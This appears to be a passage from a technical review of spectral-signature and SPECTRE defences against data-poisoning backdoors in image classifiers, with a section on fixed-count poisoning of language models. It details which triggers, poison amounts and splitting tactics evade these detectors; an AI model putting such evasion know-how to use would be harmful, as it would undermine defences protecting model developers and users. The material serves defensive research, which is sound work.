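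As the amount of poison increased, the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545. The method failed at the highest level even though the backdoor attack succeeded 97% of the time. Tamang reports this failure as unexplained. On a set of chest X-rays, the AUROC fell much less, from 0.986 to 0.940 and then to 0.894.

Much of this decline comes from using percentile ranks within each class to compare images from all classes, rather than from any change in the method's ability to find poison. Suppose half the target class is poisoned and every poisoned image ranks above every clean one in that class. The poisoned images then fill the top half of the ranks, with an average rank of 0.75. Clean images in the other classes have ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a poisoned image outranks one of them only 75% of the time on average. At the highest level of poisoning, 40,000 of the 45,000 clean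 images belong to other classes. The highest possible AUROC is therefore (40,000 × 0.75 + 5,000 × 1) / 45,000, or 0.778.

We can also calculate the AUROC within the target class, A, from the reported AUROC. On average, a poisoned image outranks a share A of the clean images in its own class and a share ε/2 + (1 − ε)A of those in other classes. The reported AUROC is the average of these two shares, weighted by the number of clean images in each group, so we can solve for A. We calculated the last two columns of this table from this equation; Tamang does not report them.

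| Dataset | Share of dataset poisoned | Contamination | Reported AUROC | Highest possible | AUROC within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.00 |
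| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.99 |

The method therefore separated poisoned from clean X-rays almost perfectly at every poisoning level, and the apparent decline comes from the percentile ranks. Another of Tamang's figures supports this reading. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, flagging the 235 highest-ranked images caught 31.1% of the poison. A perfect ranking within the target class would have caught about 30.8%, because flagging the top 5% of each class selects only about 72 images from the target class.

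On CIFAR-10, the ranking within the target class is still good when a third of the class is poisoned, and collapses only when half of it is.

### Two distances from the class mean

This probably happens because the method measures distance from the mean of the whole class, which moves towards the poisoned examples as their share grows. As in the lemma's proof, the clean centre lies ε‖Δ‖ from the overall mean and the poisoned centre lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it. If v points along the line between the two centres, the poisoned centre's outlier score is ((1 − ε)/ε)² times the clean centre's. This ratio is 100, 4 and 1 at the three contamination levels on CIFAR-10. When half the class is poisoned, the two centres have the same score however far apart they are.

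Adding more poisoned points at (5, 0) to the earlier example with eight clean points leaves v unchanged at (1, 0).

| Poisoned points | Contamination | Class mean | Score of each poisoned point | Highest clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | (1, 0) | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 33% | (1.67, 0) | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 50% | (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 12.25 |

With eight poisoned points, the two clean points at (−1, 0) have the highest scores. Four other clean points tie with the poison at 6.25, and the remaining two score 2.25. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, although the two groups are easy to separate on a plot. The poison also adds the most variance when ε is one half, so v is easiest to find there. The method loses the information that separates the groups when it squares the positions, because squaring removes which side of the mean each point is on.

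A simple model predicts how the AUROC should fall. Suppose positions along v are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and the group means are D standard deviations apart. If a poisoned and a clean example lie on opposite sides of the mean, with the poisoned one on the positive side, the poisoned one scores higher when the sum of their positions is positive. That sum has a mean of (1 − 2ε)D and a variance of 2. For a gap of at least three standard deviations, the AUROC within the class is therefore close to

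Φ((1 − 2ε)D/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For a gap of five standard deviations, this gives 0.998 at 9% contamination, 0.88 at 33% and 0.50 at 50%.

Tran and colleagues' published proof omits this factor, (1 − 2ε), in Lemma 3.2. The factor is 0.9 at 5% contamination but zero at 50%, where the score cannot separate the groups however far apart their means are.

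The CIFAR-10 results roughly fit this model. The model matches the values of 0.97 and 0.94 only if the gap between the groups grows from about 3.5 to 6.7 standard deviations as contamination rises from 9% to 33%. That is plausible if a network separates the groups further when trained on more poison. With half the class poisoned, the model predicts 0.5, but the calculated value is 0.58. A lopsided distribution in either group could explain the difference.

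This explanation is an inference, and Tamang's results don't rule out the alternative that v pointed away from the poison. A plot of the positions along v before squaring would show which is right. If this explanation is correct, the poisoned and clean images should form two groups on opposite sides of zero.

The same imbalance could explain why activation clustering also failed at this level. Tamang's version ignores any cluster that contains more than 35% of its class, because k-means, the clustering algorithm, splits even a clean class in two. At 50% contamination, a correct split would produce two equal clusters, and the rule would ignore both. Tamang proposes this explanation for clustering but treats the spectral score's failure as a separate puzzle. Both detectors assume that the poison is a minority of its class, which is not true at 50% contamination.

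It also explains why poisoning 10% of the dataset harmed detection so much less on the X-rays. The target class there held about a quarter of the images, so poison made up only 28% of the class, and the ratio of squared distances was still 6.6. In a dataset with many small classes, the ratio can fall below 1. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-100 makes 91% of the target class poison. The centre of the clean group would score 100 times as high as that of the poison, so Algorithm 1 would delete the clean images first.

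Wu and colleagues found a similar trend when they poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of CIFAR-10 with a range of triggers. When they used spectral signatures, attack success mostly rose with the amount of poison, and they suggest that the method misses more poisoned images when there are more to find. This is weaker evidence that the method fails at high contamination, because attack success also rose with the amount of poison when they used no defence. But with four other defences, which fine-tune the finished network on clean data, attack success rose at first and then fell sharply at the highest levels of poison.

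### Guessing the number of poisoned examples

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers based the removal budget on the true number of poisoned images, which a defender has to guess. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* points out that most studies fix the poisoning rate in advance and that researchers have done little work on estimating it.

If the defender's guess at the number of poisoned images is too low, some remain even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a class contains 500 poisoned images and the defender assumes 250. The method deletes 1.5 times the assumed number, or 375 images, so at least 125 poisoned ones remain. In Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel runs, networks retrained with 125 poisoned images left in the data had attack success rates of 67% to 96%. The highest number of remaining poisoned images that proved harmless in those runs was 41,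 and the defender would have to assume at least 306 to leave that few. The factor of 1.5 therefore protects against a guess that is up to about 40% too low, provided that hardly any clean images score above the poisoned ones.

If the defender's guess is too high, the method deletes more clean images. When there is a lot of poison, even a correct guess can make the method unusable, because the deletion budget applies to every class. If a defender correctly assumes 2,500 poisoned images in Tamang's middle setting, Algorithm 1 deletes 3,750 images per class and leaves fewer than 1,000 in each of the nine other classes. With 5,000 poisoned images, the budget is 7,500 per class, which is more than those classes contain. A defender facing this much poison would therefore need to identify the target class first, even if the scores ranked the images perfectly.

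A larger budget also doesn't correct a wrong direction, since v doesn't depend on the defender's guess, so the method only goes further down the same ranking. In the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, it usually found none of the 100 poisoned images despite a generous budget, while random selection would have caught about 15. The ranking was also poor in an attack on a code-completion model, where, according to *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), a defender had to remove the top 60% of the training data to catch 80% of the poison.

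How a defender should respond to uncertainty about the amount of poison depends on how the method is failing. If the poisoned images rank highest but the defender deletes too few images, deleting more will help. If 125 poisoned images are scattered at random through a class's ranking, the defender would have to delete about two thirds of the class to leave only 41. The defender may not be able to tell from the scores alone which situation applies.

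### A fixed amount of poison in a growing dataset

Low poisoning rates matter more if attackers don't need more poison to attack larger datasets. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of all four sizes they trained, although the largest models had more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

Larger models might learn from fewer examples, which could hide the effect of the extra clean text. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack still worked about equally well for the same number of poisoned documents.

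Researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model further on a smaller dataset to adjust its behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

If the same were true of classifiers, contamination would fall as datasets grow, and spectral signatures would become less effective. Suppose a target class has 250 poisoned examples, and its clean examples increase from 5,000 to 100,000. Contamination then falls from 4.8% to 0.25%, and by Tran and colleagues' lemma, the distance between the group means needed to guarantee detection rises from 11 to 49 standard deviations. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, this distance grows with the square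 root of the class size.

More data helps the defender by reducing chance variation, but not by enough. In the earlier model with 4,096 independent features of equal variance, only chance variation can hide the poison, yet the smallest detectable gap for 250 poisoned examples would still rise from 4.4 to 9 standard deviations. With real features, clean examples also differ along some directions for reasons other than chance, and collecting more examples doesn't make those differences smaller.

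It is unclear how far the language-model results generalise. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and suggest that more complex ones might need more poison. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

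A defender with a very large dataset could try to raise the contamination by splitting each class by source and analysing each group separately. This might help if the attacker controls only a few of the sources. If all 250 poisoned examples came from one website that supplied 5,000 clean ones, the contamination within that group would be 4.8% again, however large the rest of the dataset was. Splitting a class at random would not help, because each part would have about the same contamination as the whole.

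## What happens when clean examples vary more than the poison does?

Clean photographs of the same class differ in pose, background, lighting and much else. The top singular vector v points along the largest source of variation. If that source is pose, the outlier scores rank images by how unusual their pose is, and the trigger hardly affects the ranking. This is more likely when there is little poison, but it can also happen when there is plenty and the poisoned images are well separated from the clean ones.

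### A worked example

Suppose a class has two independent features, one reflecting pose and the other responding to the trigger. The clean examples have a variance of 100 along the pose axis and 1 along the trigger axis. The poisoned examples make up 10% of the class and have the same variances, but the trigger shifts them by 8 along the trigger axis.

By the formula from the lemma's proof, the shift adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 8² = 5.76 to the variance along the trigger axis, raising it to 6.76. The variance along the pose axis is still 100, so v points along the pose axis, where the two groups have the same distribution. If the class has 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, Algorithm 1 deletes 750 examples and catches about 75 poisoned ones, about as many as random deletion would. Along the trigger axis, the group means are 8 standard deviations apart, so a defender who measured positions there would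 find practically all the poison.

More poison would not help. Even with half the class poisoned, the variance along the trigger axis is only 17.

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which all the poisoned examples lie at a single point along a direction where clean examples vary little. As the clean variance in the other directions grows, the poison ends up near the centre of the class along v. The method then deletes only clean examples, which increases the poisoned share of the data. This would explain why the earlier run deleted 187 images but none of the 125 poisoned trucks.

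Hayase and colleagues found the same pattern in real features. They plotted a class containing 250 poisoned images along the two directions of greatest variance, and the poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones. The poison was visible on the plane that best separates the two groups, but the features varied less there, and finding that plane required knowing which images were poisoned. They attribute the original method's failure in most of the attacks they tested to signatures hidden in low-variance directions.

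### Whitening with the clean covariance

The remedy is to measure each direction in units of its clean variation. In the example, this means dividing positions along the pose axis by 10 and leaving those along the trigger axis unchanged.

| | Pose axis | Trigger axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the clean examples | 100 | 1 |
| Variance of the whole class | 100 | 6.76 |
| Whole class, whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 6.76 |
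| Whole class, whitened with its own covariance | 1 | 1 |

After whitening with the clean covariance, v points along the trigger axis. The change also matters for Lemma 3.1. Before whitening, the lemma requires the group means to be at least 77 apart. Afterwards it requires 7.7, and they are 8 apart. (With the missing factor in the proof restored, the requirement is 8.6, so the example falls just short of a guarantee.)

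The defender doesn't know the clean covariance, and using the covariance of the whole class instead hides the poison again, as the last row shows. Every direction then has the same variance, so v is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that in high dimensions an arbitrary direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the poison.

Distance from the mean can still reveal a little after this ordinary whitening. The total variance in the poison's direction is now 1, and the poison can't contribute more than that, so the squared distance from the class mean to the centre of the poison is at most (1 − ε)/ε, however strong the trigger is. With 10% contamination, the limit is 9. With 100 normally distributed features, the squared distances of clean examples average about 100 and have a standard deviation of about 14, so an extra 9 makes little difference. Whitening with the clean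 covariance does not impose this limit.

There are several ways to estimate the clean covariance. In one experiment, *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) used about 5,000 separate clean images, but the defender in Tran and colleagues' threat model has no such images. *Demon in the Variant* (2019), which introduced the SCAn detector, describes each image's features as an identity vector for its class plus some variation, and looks for a class that is inconsistent with the others. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned class.

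### The steps of SPECTRE

After choosing a target class, SPECTRE processes its features as follows:

1. Subtract the class mean and keep only the k directions with the most variance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator.
3. Subtract the estimated mean and whiten the features with the estimated covariance.
4. Give each example a QUE score and delete the highest scorers, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples.

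The defender then retrains the network from scratch, as in the original method.

Step 1 makes the estimate in step 2 feasible, but like Algorithm 1, it ranks directions by their variance in the whole class. The poison's direction must therefore still be among the top k, though it no longer has to come first.

The estimator in step 2 comes from Diakonikolas and colleagues. It pairs up the examples and subtracts one member of each pair from the other, which cancels the unknown mean. It then looks for a quadratic function of the features that varies more than it would if the data were normally distributed. Poison that distorts the covariance must produce this excess variation, just as poison that shifts the mean must increase the variance. The estimator deletes the examples where the function takes extreme values and repeats the search until it finds no excess variation. It then estimates the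 mean with a similar filter. For normally distributed clean data and a large enough sample, the relative error in the covariance is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), regardless of the number of features.

Step 3 measures positions from the estimated clean mean, while Algorithm 1 measures them from the mean of the whole class. In principle, using the clean mean also solves the problem at high contamination, because the clean centre stays at zero however much poison there is. But the estimator's guarantee covers only fairly small amounts of poison.

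The QUE score in step 4 is easier to interpret when written out direction by direction. Let λⱼ be the variance of the whitened features along their j-th principal direction, measured around the estimated clean mean, and let xⱼ be an example's position along it. The formula given earlier is then a weighted average of squared positions:

τ = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ² / Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)).

A direction with only clean variation has λⱼ = 1 and a weight of 1. The top direction has a weight of e^α, which is about 55 when α is 4. If k is 60 and the poison affects only one direction, that direction gets 48% of the total weight.

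Dong and colleagues, who devised the score, derive these weights by maximising an entropy term, which is larger when the weight is spread over more directions, plus α times the average variance in the chosen directions. α sets the trade-off between the two, and they found that a value of 4 worked well on artificial data, word vectors and CIFAR-10 images with artificial dead pixels.

### Which steps matter?

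Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE with steps removed. Besides pixel triggers, they used a periodic trigger, a faint wave that covers the whole image and repeats every four pixels. Some attacks divide the poisoned images into groups and give each group a different pixel or wave. The table shows how many poisoned images each version deleted. All versions except the original use the reduced dimensions and the QUE score.

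| Trigger | Poisoned images | Original method | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening (SPECTRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One wave | 500 | 19 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| One wave | 250 | 2 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
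| Two waves | 500 | 176 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two waves | 250 | 10 | 10 | 115 | 248 |

With 250 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the new score alone raises the number of poisoned images deleted from 103 to 131. Ordinary whitening raises it to 203, and robust whitening to 249. After retraining, the attack succeeds 88% of the time with the original method and 0.1% of the time with SPECTRE.

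The single-wave trigger gives the clearest evidence that clean variation hides the poison. The original method deleted only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, while random deletion would have removed about 68. Scoring several directions without whitening made no difference, but ordinary whitening raised the number of poisoned images removed to 421, and robust whitening raised it to 493. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time with the original method, about the same as before the deletion. With SPECTRE, it succeeded 0.4% of the time.

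The network had learned this backdoor very well, which shows that even a strongly learned trigger may not dominate the top direction. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, most of the poison that the defence missed came from weakly learned backdoors. SPECTRE also worked against the wave when there were only 31 poisoned images, deleting 28 of them and reducing the attack success rate from 32% to 0.3%.

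Ordinary whitening does better in these tests than the two-axis example suggests. It removes the large clean variation, and distance from the mean can still expose some of the poison. But the QUE score can't give more weight to the poison's direction, because after ordinary whitening every λⱼ is 1 and the fraction in the exponent is zero divided by zero. With two waves and 500 poisoned images, ordinary whitening did worse than no whitening.

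Whitening doesn't always need robust estimation. In one attack, the 125 poisoned images were real pictures of deer, correctly labelled but altered to be hard to recognise, with a small patch in each corner. Whitening removed all 125 whether or not it used robust estimation, and the version without whitening removed one.

### When the poison spreads over several directions

Even with perfect whitening, a score based on one direction can miss part of the poison. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The attacker puts a red pixel on 6% of the class and a blue pixel on another 4%, and each pixel shifts the features by 8 along its own axis. Measured from the clean mean, the variance is 1 + 0.06 × 64 = 4.84 along the red axis and 1 + 0.04 × 64 = 3.56 along the blue axis. The top direction is therefore the red axis. Examples with a blue pixel look like clean ones along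 that axis, so the score misses them, and they make up 40% of the poison.

The QUE score with α = 4 gives the red axis a weight of 55, the blue axis a weight of 14 and every other direction a weight of 1. With 100 features, an example with a blue pixel scores 6.5 times as high as a clean one on average.

Splitting the poison among several trigger pixels works well against the original defence. When Hayase and colleagues poisoned 500 pictures of trucks, the defence deleted 471 if they all had the same pixel, 172 if they were split between two pixels and 147 if they were split among three. The attacker loses little, because test images can carry all the pixels at once. The three-pixel attack succeeded 99% of the time.

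A defender could also filter in repeated rounds, as algorithms from robust statistics do, but this can be slow. Dong and colleagues note that an adversary who spreads outliers over d directions can force such a filter to run up to d rounds. If the filter uses a version of the QUE score, the number of rounds grows only with the square of log d.

Using more directions helps little if they aren't scaled properly. In the example with the pose and trigger axes, we could score each point by adding its squared positions along both. Poisoned examples would score 153 on average and clean ones 102. But differences in pose alone give these scores a standard deviation of about 141, so the average difference of 51 is hard to notice.

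Even after whitening, weighting every direction equally works only if there are few directions. A shift of 8 adds 64 to an example's squared distance from the clean mean. With 100 features, this is about 4.5 standard deviations of the clean examples' squared distances, but with 4,096 it is only 0.7.

Variation among clean examples and the use of a single direction are separate problems, and some attacks involve only one of them. In an attack with two waves and 500 poisoned images, switching to the QUE score without whitening raised the number of poisoned images deleted from 176 to 457, so the main obstacle there was the use of a single direction.

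### What theory supports the repair?

Wang and colleagues proved what they describe as the first guarantee for a defence of this kind. If the poisoned share is ε, filtering reduces it to a constant times a higher power of ε, such as ε³. The guarantee requires the whitened group means to be at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ) apart, where ξ is an upper limit on the variance of the poison relative to the clean data and must be less than 1.

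As poison becomes rarer, the required distance grows much more slowly than in Lemma 3.1. If contamination falls from 10% to 1%, the distance required by the lemma grows 3.2-fold, while √log(1/ε) grows only 1.4-fold. This helps explain why SPECTRE can find such small amounts of poison.

However, the theorem makes the strong assumptions that both groups are normally distributed and that the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. In the one-pixel attack with 500 images, Hayase and colleagues found that the whitened poison varied a lot in many directions, which probably violates the second assumption. The proof covers only scoring by the top direction, not the QUE score with α = 4. It also requires at least on the order of d²/ε³ examples, which is about 29 million for 60 features and 5% contamination, before constants and logarithms. The experiments are therefore much stronger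 evidence for SPECTRE than the theorem is.

### What SPECTRE still requires

The defender still has to guess how many examples are poisoned, and SPECTRE uses the guess in more places than the original method does. The guess affects the robust estimate, the choice of k and the number of examples deleted. When Yang and colleagues compared detectors in 2026, they gave SPECTRE both the target class and the true number of poisoned examples.

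The defender also has to choose k, since no single value works for every attack. If k is too small, the poison's direction may not be among the k directions. If k is too large, the extra directions may include some in which the clean data has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

The covariance estimator assumes that clean features are roughly normal, so heavy tails can distort its estimate. It treats any excess of extreme values as a sign of contamination, even when they come from unusual clean images. Small natural subgroups can be mistaken for contamination for the same reason. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans with artificial noise added. It removed most of the noise, but also some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey.

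The few poisoned examples that a filter misses can also add up when training never stops. Wang and colleagues adapted SPECTRE to federated learning, where it filtered out suspicious clients in each round. When 15% of clients were malicious, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 still reached 76%. They reduced it to 1.4% by using a second model for inputs that the main model assigned to the target class. They trained this second model only on clients that passed the filter, and stopped its training early.

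SPECTRE also fails for some pairs of classes. According to the abstract of Hayase and colleagues' paper, it completely removes the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their appendix contains exceptions. Against one-pixel triggers, it removed at least 94% of the poison for all nine additional pairs of classes. Against three-pixel triggers, the results were much less consistent:

| Attack with three pixels | Poisoned images | Deleted by SPECTRE | Attack success, before → after |
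|---|---|---|---|
| Cars as horses | 500 | 498 | 98.6% → 0.0% |
| Planes as trucks | 500 | 374 | 99.5% → 57.6% |
| Dogs as cats | 500 | 400 | 99.8% → 14.6% |
| Deer as cars | 125 | 0 | 53.6% → 34.6% |
| Dogs as cats | 125 | 1 | 53.3% → 66.8% |

Hayase and colleagues suggest that the network had already merged the two groups' features. That could explain these failures, since whitening can't restore a difference the features no longer contain. In the last two rows, SPECTRE may instead have chosen the wrong target class. It always chose correctly when an attack's success rate was above 33%, but that rate appears to refer to test images with a single trigger pixel, and by that measure these two attacks succeeded only 16% and 22% of the time. A wrong choice can't explain the result for planes labelled as trucks, because SPECTRE found 374 of the poisoned images there. The 126 it missed were enough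 to keep the backdoor working.

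## How does the method do against other triggers?

The most useful comparison of triggers other than small patches and single pixels comes from Qi and colleagues, who ran six published attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, a small image network. Each attack poisoned 150 images, about 3% of the target class, and the results are averages over three runs. More recent work adds little, because Yang and colleagues left spectral signatures out of their 2026 comparison and Tamang tested only a white square.

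The six attacks use these triggers:

- **Patch** (BadNets): a small pattern in a fixed place.
- **Blended**: a second picture laid over the whole image at 20% opacity.
- **Sample-specific** (ISSBA): faint noise that a network computes separately for each image.
- **Input-dependent** (the IAD attack mentioned earlier): a pattern generated to suit each image.
- **Clean-label**: a trigger on correctly labelled pictures of the target class, altered to be hard to recognise.
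- **Source-specific** (TaCT): a square that changes the prediction only for pictures from chosen classes.

In the last three columns of the table, the first figure is the share of the poison deleted and the second is the attack success rate after retraining.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 100.0% / 1.1% | 100.0% / 0.8% |
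| Blended | 89.0% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 0.0% / 87.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% |
| Sample-specific | 95.3% | 63.5% / 1.1% | 0.0% / 95.3% | 100.0% / 1.0% |
| Input-dependent | 97.5% | 87.8% / 72.4% | 30.6% / 69.7% | 99.8% / 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% / 40.8% | 33.3% / 62.2% | 100.0% / 1.6% |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 62.9% / 96.4% | 33.1% / 65.2% | 100.0% / 1.7% |

Spectral signatures disabled two of the six backdoors, activation clustering disabled one, and SPECTRE disabled all six.

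These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without random flips and shifts of the images, and reported whichever result was better for the defence, a choice a real defender can't make. They also wrote the paper to introduce new attacks that evade these defences, so they had no reason to make the defences look weak against older ones.

### Why the share deleted does not predict the outcome

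Spectral signatures removed almost the same share of the poisoned images in the sample-specific and source-specific attacks, leaving about 55 of 150 in each case. After retraining, the sample-specific attack succeeded 1.1% of the time and the source-specific attack 96.4%. The input-dependent attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time, although only about 18 poisoned images remained.

The main reason is that some attacks need far fewer poisoned examples than others. When Qi and colleagues ran the blended attack with less poison and no defence, it succeeded 69.7% of the time with 50 poisoned images and 81.4% with 100, so the 69 that spectral signatures left behind were enough for the attack to work. The sample-specific attack needs more. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), which shares four authors with Qi and colleagues' paper, reports that the method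 found 94.7% of the sample-specific poison in one test. Judging by the shares of images deleted, there were about 1,000 poisoned images, so about 53 remained, and the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

According to Qi and colleagues, WaNet, the warping attack, needs even more poisoned images, about 1,000, to plant a backdoor that works reasonably often. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach*, the method found 87.2% of the warped images. By the same kind of calculation, that left about 320 in the data, but the attack success rate was only 3.6%.

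The number of poisoned images left is only part of the explanation. The defence deletes the images with the highest outlier scores, and the network may learn the trigger less well from the poisoned images that remain.

Averaging over runs also hides some of the relationship. Activation clustering deleted 33.3% of the clean-label poison on average, which suggests that it caught all of it in one run and none in the other two. The attack success rate fits this, since two thirds of 93.6% is 62.4%, and the reported average is 62.2%. The spectral signatures average of 94.4% deleted could likewise mean two nearly perfect runs and one that left about 25 poisoned images, enough to keep the backdoor working in that run.

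In two tests on German traffic signs, the method deleted about half of the clean images. Deleting images at random at that rate would have caught about half of the poison, so a detection rate can mean little on its own.

| Trigger on traffic signs | Poison deleted | Clean images deleted | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 54.0% | 49.7% | 70.0% → 7.1% |
| Faint wave on correctly labelled images | 61.2% | 49.8% | 52.9% → 49.6% |

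The method barely detected the warped images, but removing half of them was enough to disable that attack. It was slightly better at detecting images with the wave trigger, but that attack was almost unaffected.

### The same attack in a different set-up

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach* also reports tests of five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10, apparently with the same number of poisoned images (150). The main differences are a larger network, ResNet-18, and how the results were selected. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

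| Trigger | ResNet-20: deleted | Attack success after | ResNet-18: deleted | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Blended | 53.8% | 58.6% | 91.8 ± 7.4% | 7.3 ± 3.1% |
| Input-dependent | 87.8% | 72.4% | 68.0 ± 21.5% | 60.3 ± 38.2% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 40.8% | 58.7 ± 33.8% | 54.2 ± 39.8% |
| Source-specific | 62.9% | 96.4% | 25.3 ± 28.3% | 98.7 ± 0.1% |

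Only the patch and source-specific attacks had the same outcome in both set-ups. The method disabled the blended backdoor in one set-up but not in the other. For the input-dependent and clean-label attacks, results varied so much between ResNet-18 runs that a single run would be very weak evidence.

The method can also fail against a fixed trigger. In the same ResNet-18 tests, it found only 18.0% of the images marked with Trojan, a computer-generated pattern, and the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time afterwards. The paper introduces a competing detector, which would look better if older methods did badly. But the same table shows the method doing well against the patch and blended attacks, so a generally poor implementation probably isn't the explanation.

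Adding more poison made the defence work better against some triggers but worse against at least one other. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images from 150 to 300, the share of them that the defence deleted rose from 53.8% to 67.0% for the blended attack and from 94.4% to 100% for the clean-label one. For the sample-specific attack, it fell from 63.5% to 19.3%. That left about 242 poisoned images, and 150 had been enough for a 95.3% attack success rate, so the backdoor almost certainly survived. High contamination can't explain this drop, because 300 images are only about 6% of the class.

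The dataset also matters. On traffic signs, spectral signatures found 97.5% of the source-specific poison in Qi and colleagues' tests and 98.7% in the ResNet-18 tests, where attack success fell from 99.8% to 0.2%. SPECTRE found none in either case, so the original method is sometimes the better choice. One possible reason spectral signatures succeeded is that the dataset has 43 classes, which raises the contamination. The method also deleted more data, including 17.8% of the clean images in Qi and colleagues' test.

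But the blended attack on traffic signs succeeded 72.9% of the time after the method had found 93.7% of the poison. On CIFAR-10, with the same network and a slightly lower detection rate, it succeeded only 7.3% of the time. The backdoor also kept working in the *PiDAn* traffic-sign test mentioned earlier, but the removal budget there was only 15%.

Qi and colleagues also used Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Spectral signatures found 21.4% of the blended poison and 70.2% of the images with a Firefox logo patch. SPECTRE found all of the poison in both attacks, which suggests that the features contained a usable signal that the original score missed.

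### Poison that looks like its label

In the mislabelled attacks above, a person could in principle notice the wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* describes poison that is harder to spot, because each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class, has the correct label and contains no visible trigger. The trigger, a small coloured patch, appears only when the attacker uses the finished model. A poisoned network trained to tell two classes apart misclassified about 56% of the triggered images, while a clean network misclassified about 1%.

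The poor results mentioned earlier come from a test on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, in which the defence deleted 135 of the 900 images in each target class. It found none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

The paper's explanation is that the poisoned images resemble the clean images of the target class in feature space, so there is little separation to detect. A plot of one pair of classes supports this. The results also suggest that the poisoned images were closer to the class mean along the top singular vector v than most of the clean ones. If the scores had been unrelated to the poison, the chance of finding no poisoned images in a given pair would have been less than one in ten million.

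The defender knew which class was poisoned, but this test was unusually hard because the main experiments retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet. Tran and colleagues expect training to amplify the trigger in a network's features, but here the earlier layers never saw the poison, so training could not amplify the trigger in their features. The attack became weaker when it targeted an earlier layer and the last three layers were all retrained, but the paper does not report whether the poison also became easier to detect.

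In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, poisons designed to blend in with clean images reduced the elimination rate to between 10% and 13%.

### Benchmarks with a lot of poison

The method looks worse in larger benchmarks, partly because they use much more poison. Wu and colleagues judged spectral signatures and activation clustering "quite ineffective" on all four of their datasets, and unsuitable for further use. They based this on an overview of tests that poisoned 5% of the whole dataset. At that rate, poison makes up about a third of the target class on CIFAR-10, 84% on CIFAR-100 and 91% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On the last two, the method can be expected to fail whatever the trigger, because most of the target class is poison.

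Wu and colleagues also found that most defences could remove the patch backdoor, but the blended attack remained effective against all of them. This agrees with the finding that a few dozen blended images are enough to keep the backdoor working.

*PSBD* (2024), which introduces another competing detector, gives figures that separate the effect of the trigger from that of the amount of poison. Each figure is an average over ten runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

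| Trigger | Poison found, 5% of dataset poisoned | Poison found, 10% of dataset poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (3 × 3 checkerboard) | 97.7% | 38.9% |
| Blended | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| Trojan | 92.5% | 30.2% |
| Warping | 82.0% | 45.6% |
| Sample-specific | 87.7% | 43.6% |

The amount of poison explains the method's failure at the higher level better than the paper's suggestion that large or complex triggers leave a signature that is hard to capture. The small checkerboard fails at that level too, and all five triggers were fairly easy to find with half as much poison. At 10%, slightly more than half of the target class is poison, which is about where the score failed in Tamang's tests too.

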